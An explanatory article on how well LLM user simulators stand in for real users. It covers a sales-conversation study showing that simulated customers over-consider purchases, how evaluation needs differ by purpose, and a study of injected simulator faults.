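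In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were free to refuse, and 793 of the conversations ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a simulator wrote the customer's next message based on everything said so far. A language model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). If the real customer wrote "I'm busy" (0) and the simulated one seriously considered the offer (3), the error was +3.

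The average error was 0.09 for customers who eventually paid and 0.40 for those who didn't. Among the non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. The customer was considering a purchase in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones.

Real customers often ask about the price, so a judge who read one such message would have no reason to suspect a machine. The simulator is unrealistic only if it asks far more often than they do. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered the purchase 75% of the time and real customers 45%, so a company that trained a sales agent on these simulators would probably overestimate how well pitching works.

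Telling the simulator it could be impatient or uninterested reduced the average error to about a fifth, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed. Chen concludes that better prompting can't solve the problem. However, even a perfect simulator would show such a difference, because it can't predict with certainty who will eventually pay. Suppose at the same point in a conversation, half of customers say "not now" and later leave, while the other half ask about the price and later pay. A perfect simulator would give each reply half the time, so it would seem too interested compared with the customers who left and not interested enough compared with those who paid. The instruction may therefore have helped more than Chen suggests.

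### Which measure answers which need

If people will talk to a simulator themselves, as trainee doctors do with a simulated patient, it should be scored on how realistic judges find it. Annotators can label transcripts as human or bot, or an LLM judge can compare them with real ones, as in *MirrorBench*. Judges should read whole conversations, because they can't tell from a single message whether the simulated user keeps to a goal or knows when to stop.

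A company that uses a simulator to predict what customers will choose or when they will leave needs to measure how well the simulator's behaviour matches theirs. It should compare the simulator with people who face a real choice, including how often each group makes each decision. The simulator doesn't have to reproduce each person's exact words.

For a developer choosing between two assistants, the user simulator's effect on their scores matters most. A simulator that overstates every assistant's success rate by 10 points would still rank them correctly. The comparison becomes misleading when the simulator helps one assistant more than the other, for example by accepting the kind of mistake that assistant tends to make.

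Existing measures of simulated users can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal, accepting broken work or favouring one agent. Three earlier sets of measures each detected only five or six, and none detected favouritism. Their combined scores were higher for simulated users told to accept broken work than for normal ones.

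Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose separate scores for how well a simulator ranks agents, how closely its simulated users as a group behave like real ones, and whether each simulated user stays true to the person it represents. The scores detected all ten faults, but the same researchers designed both the scores and the faults. None of the six simulators they tested was best on all three scores. The one from *SimulatorArena* ranked agents most accurately, while the researchers' own simulator reproduced users' behaviour better.

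Simulators can still save a lot of work. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using them to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking stays the same.
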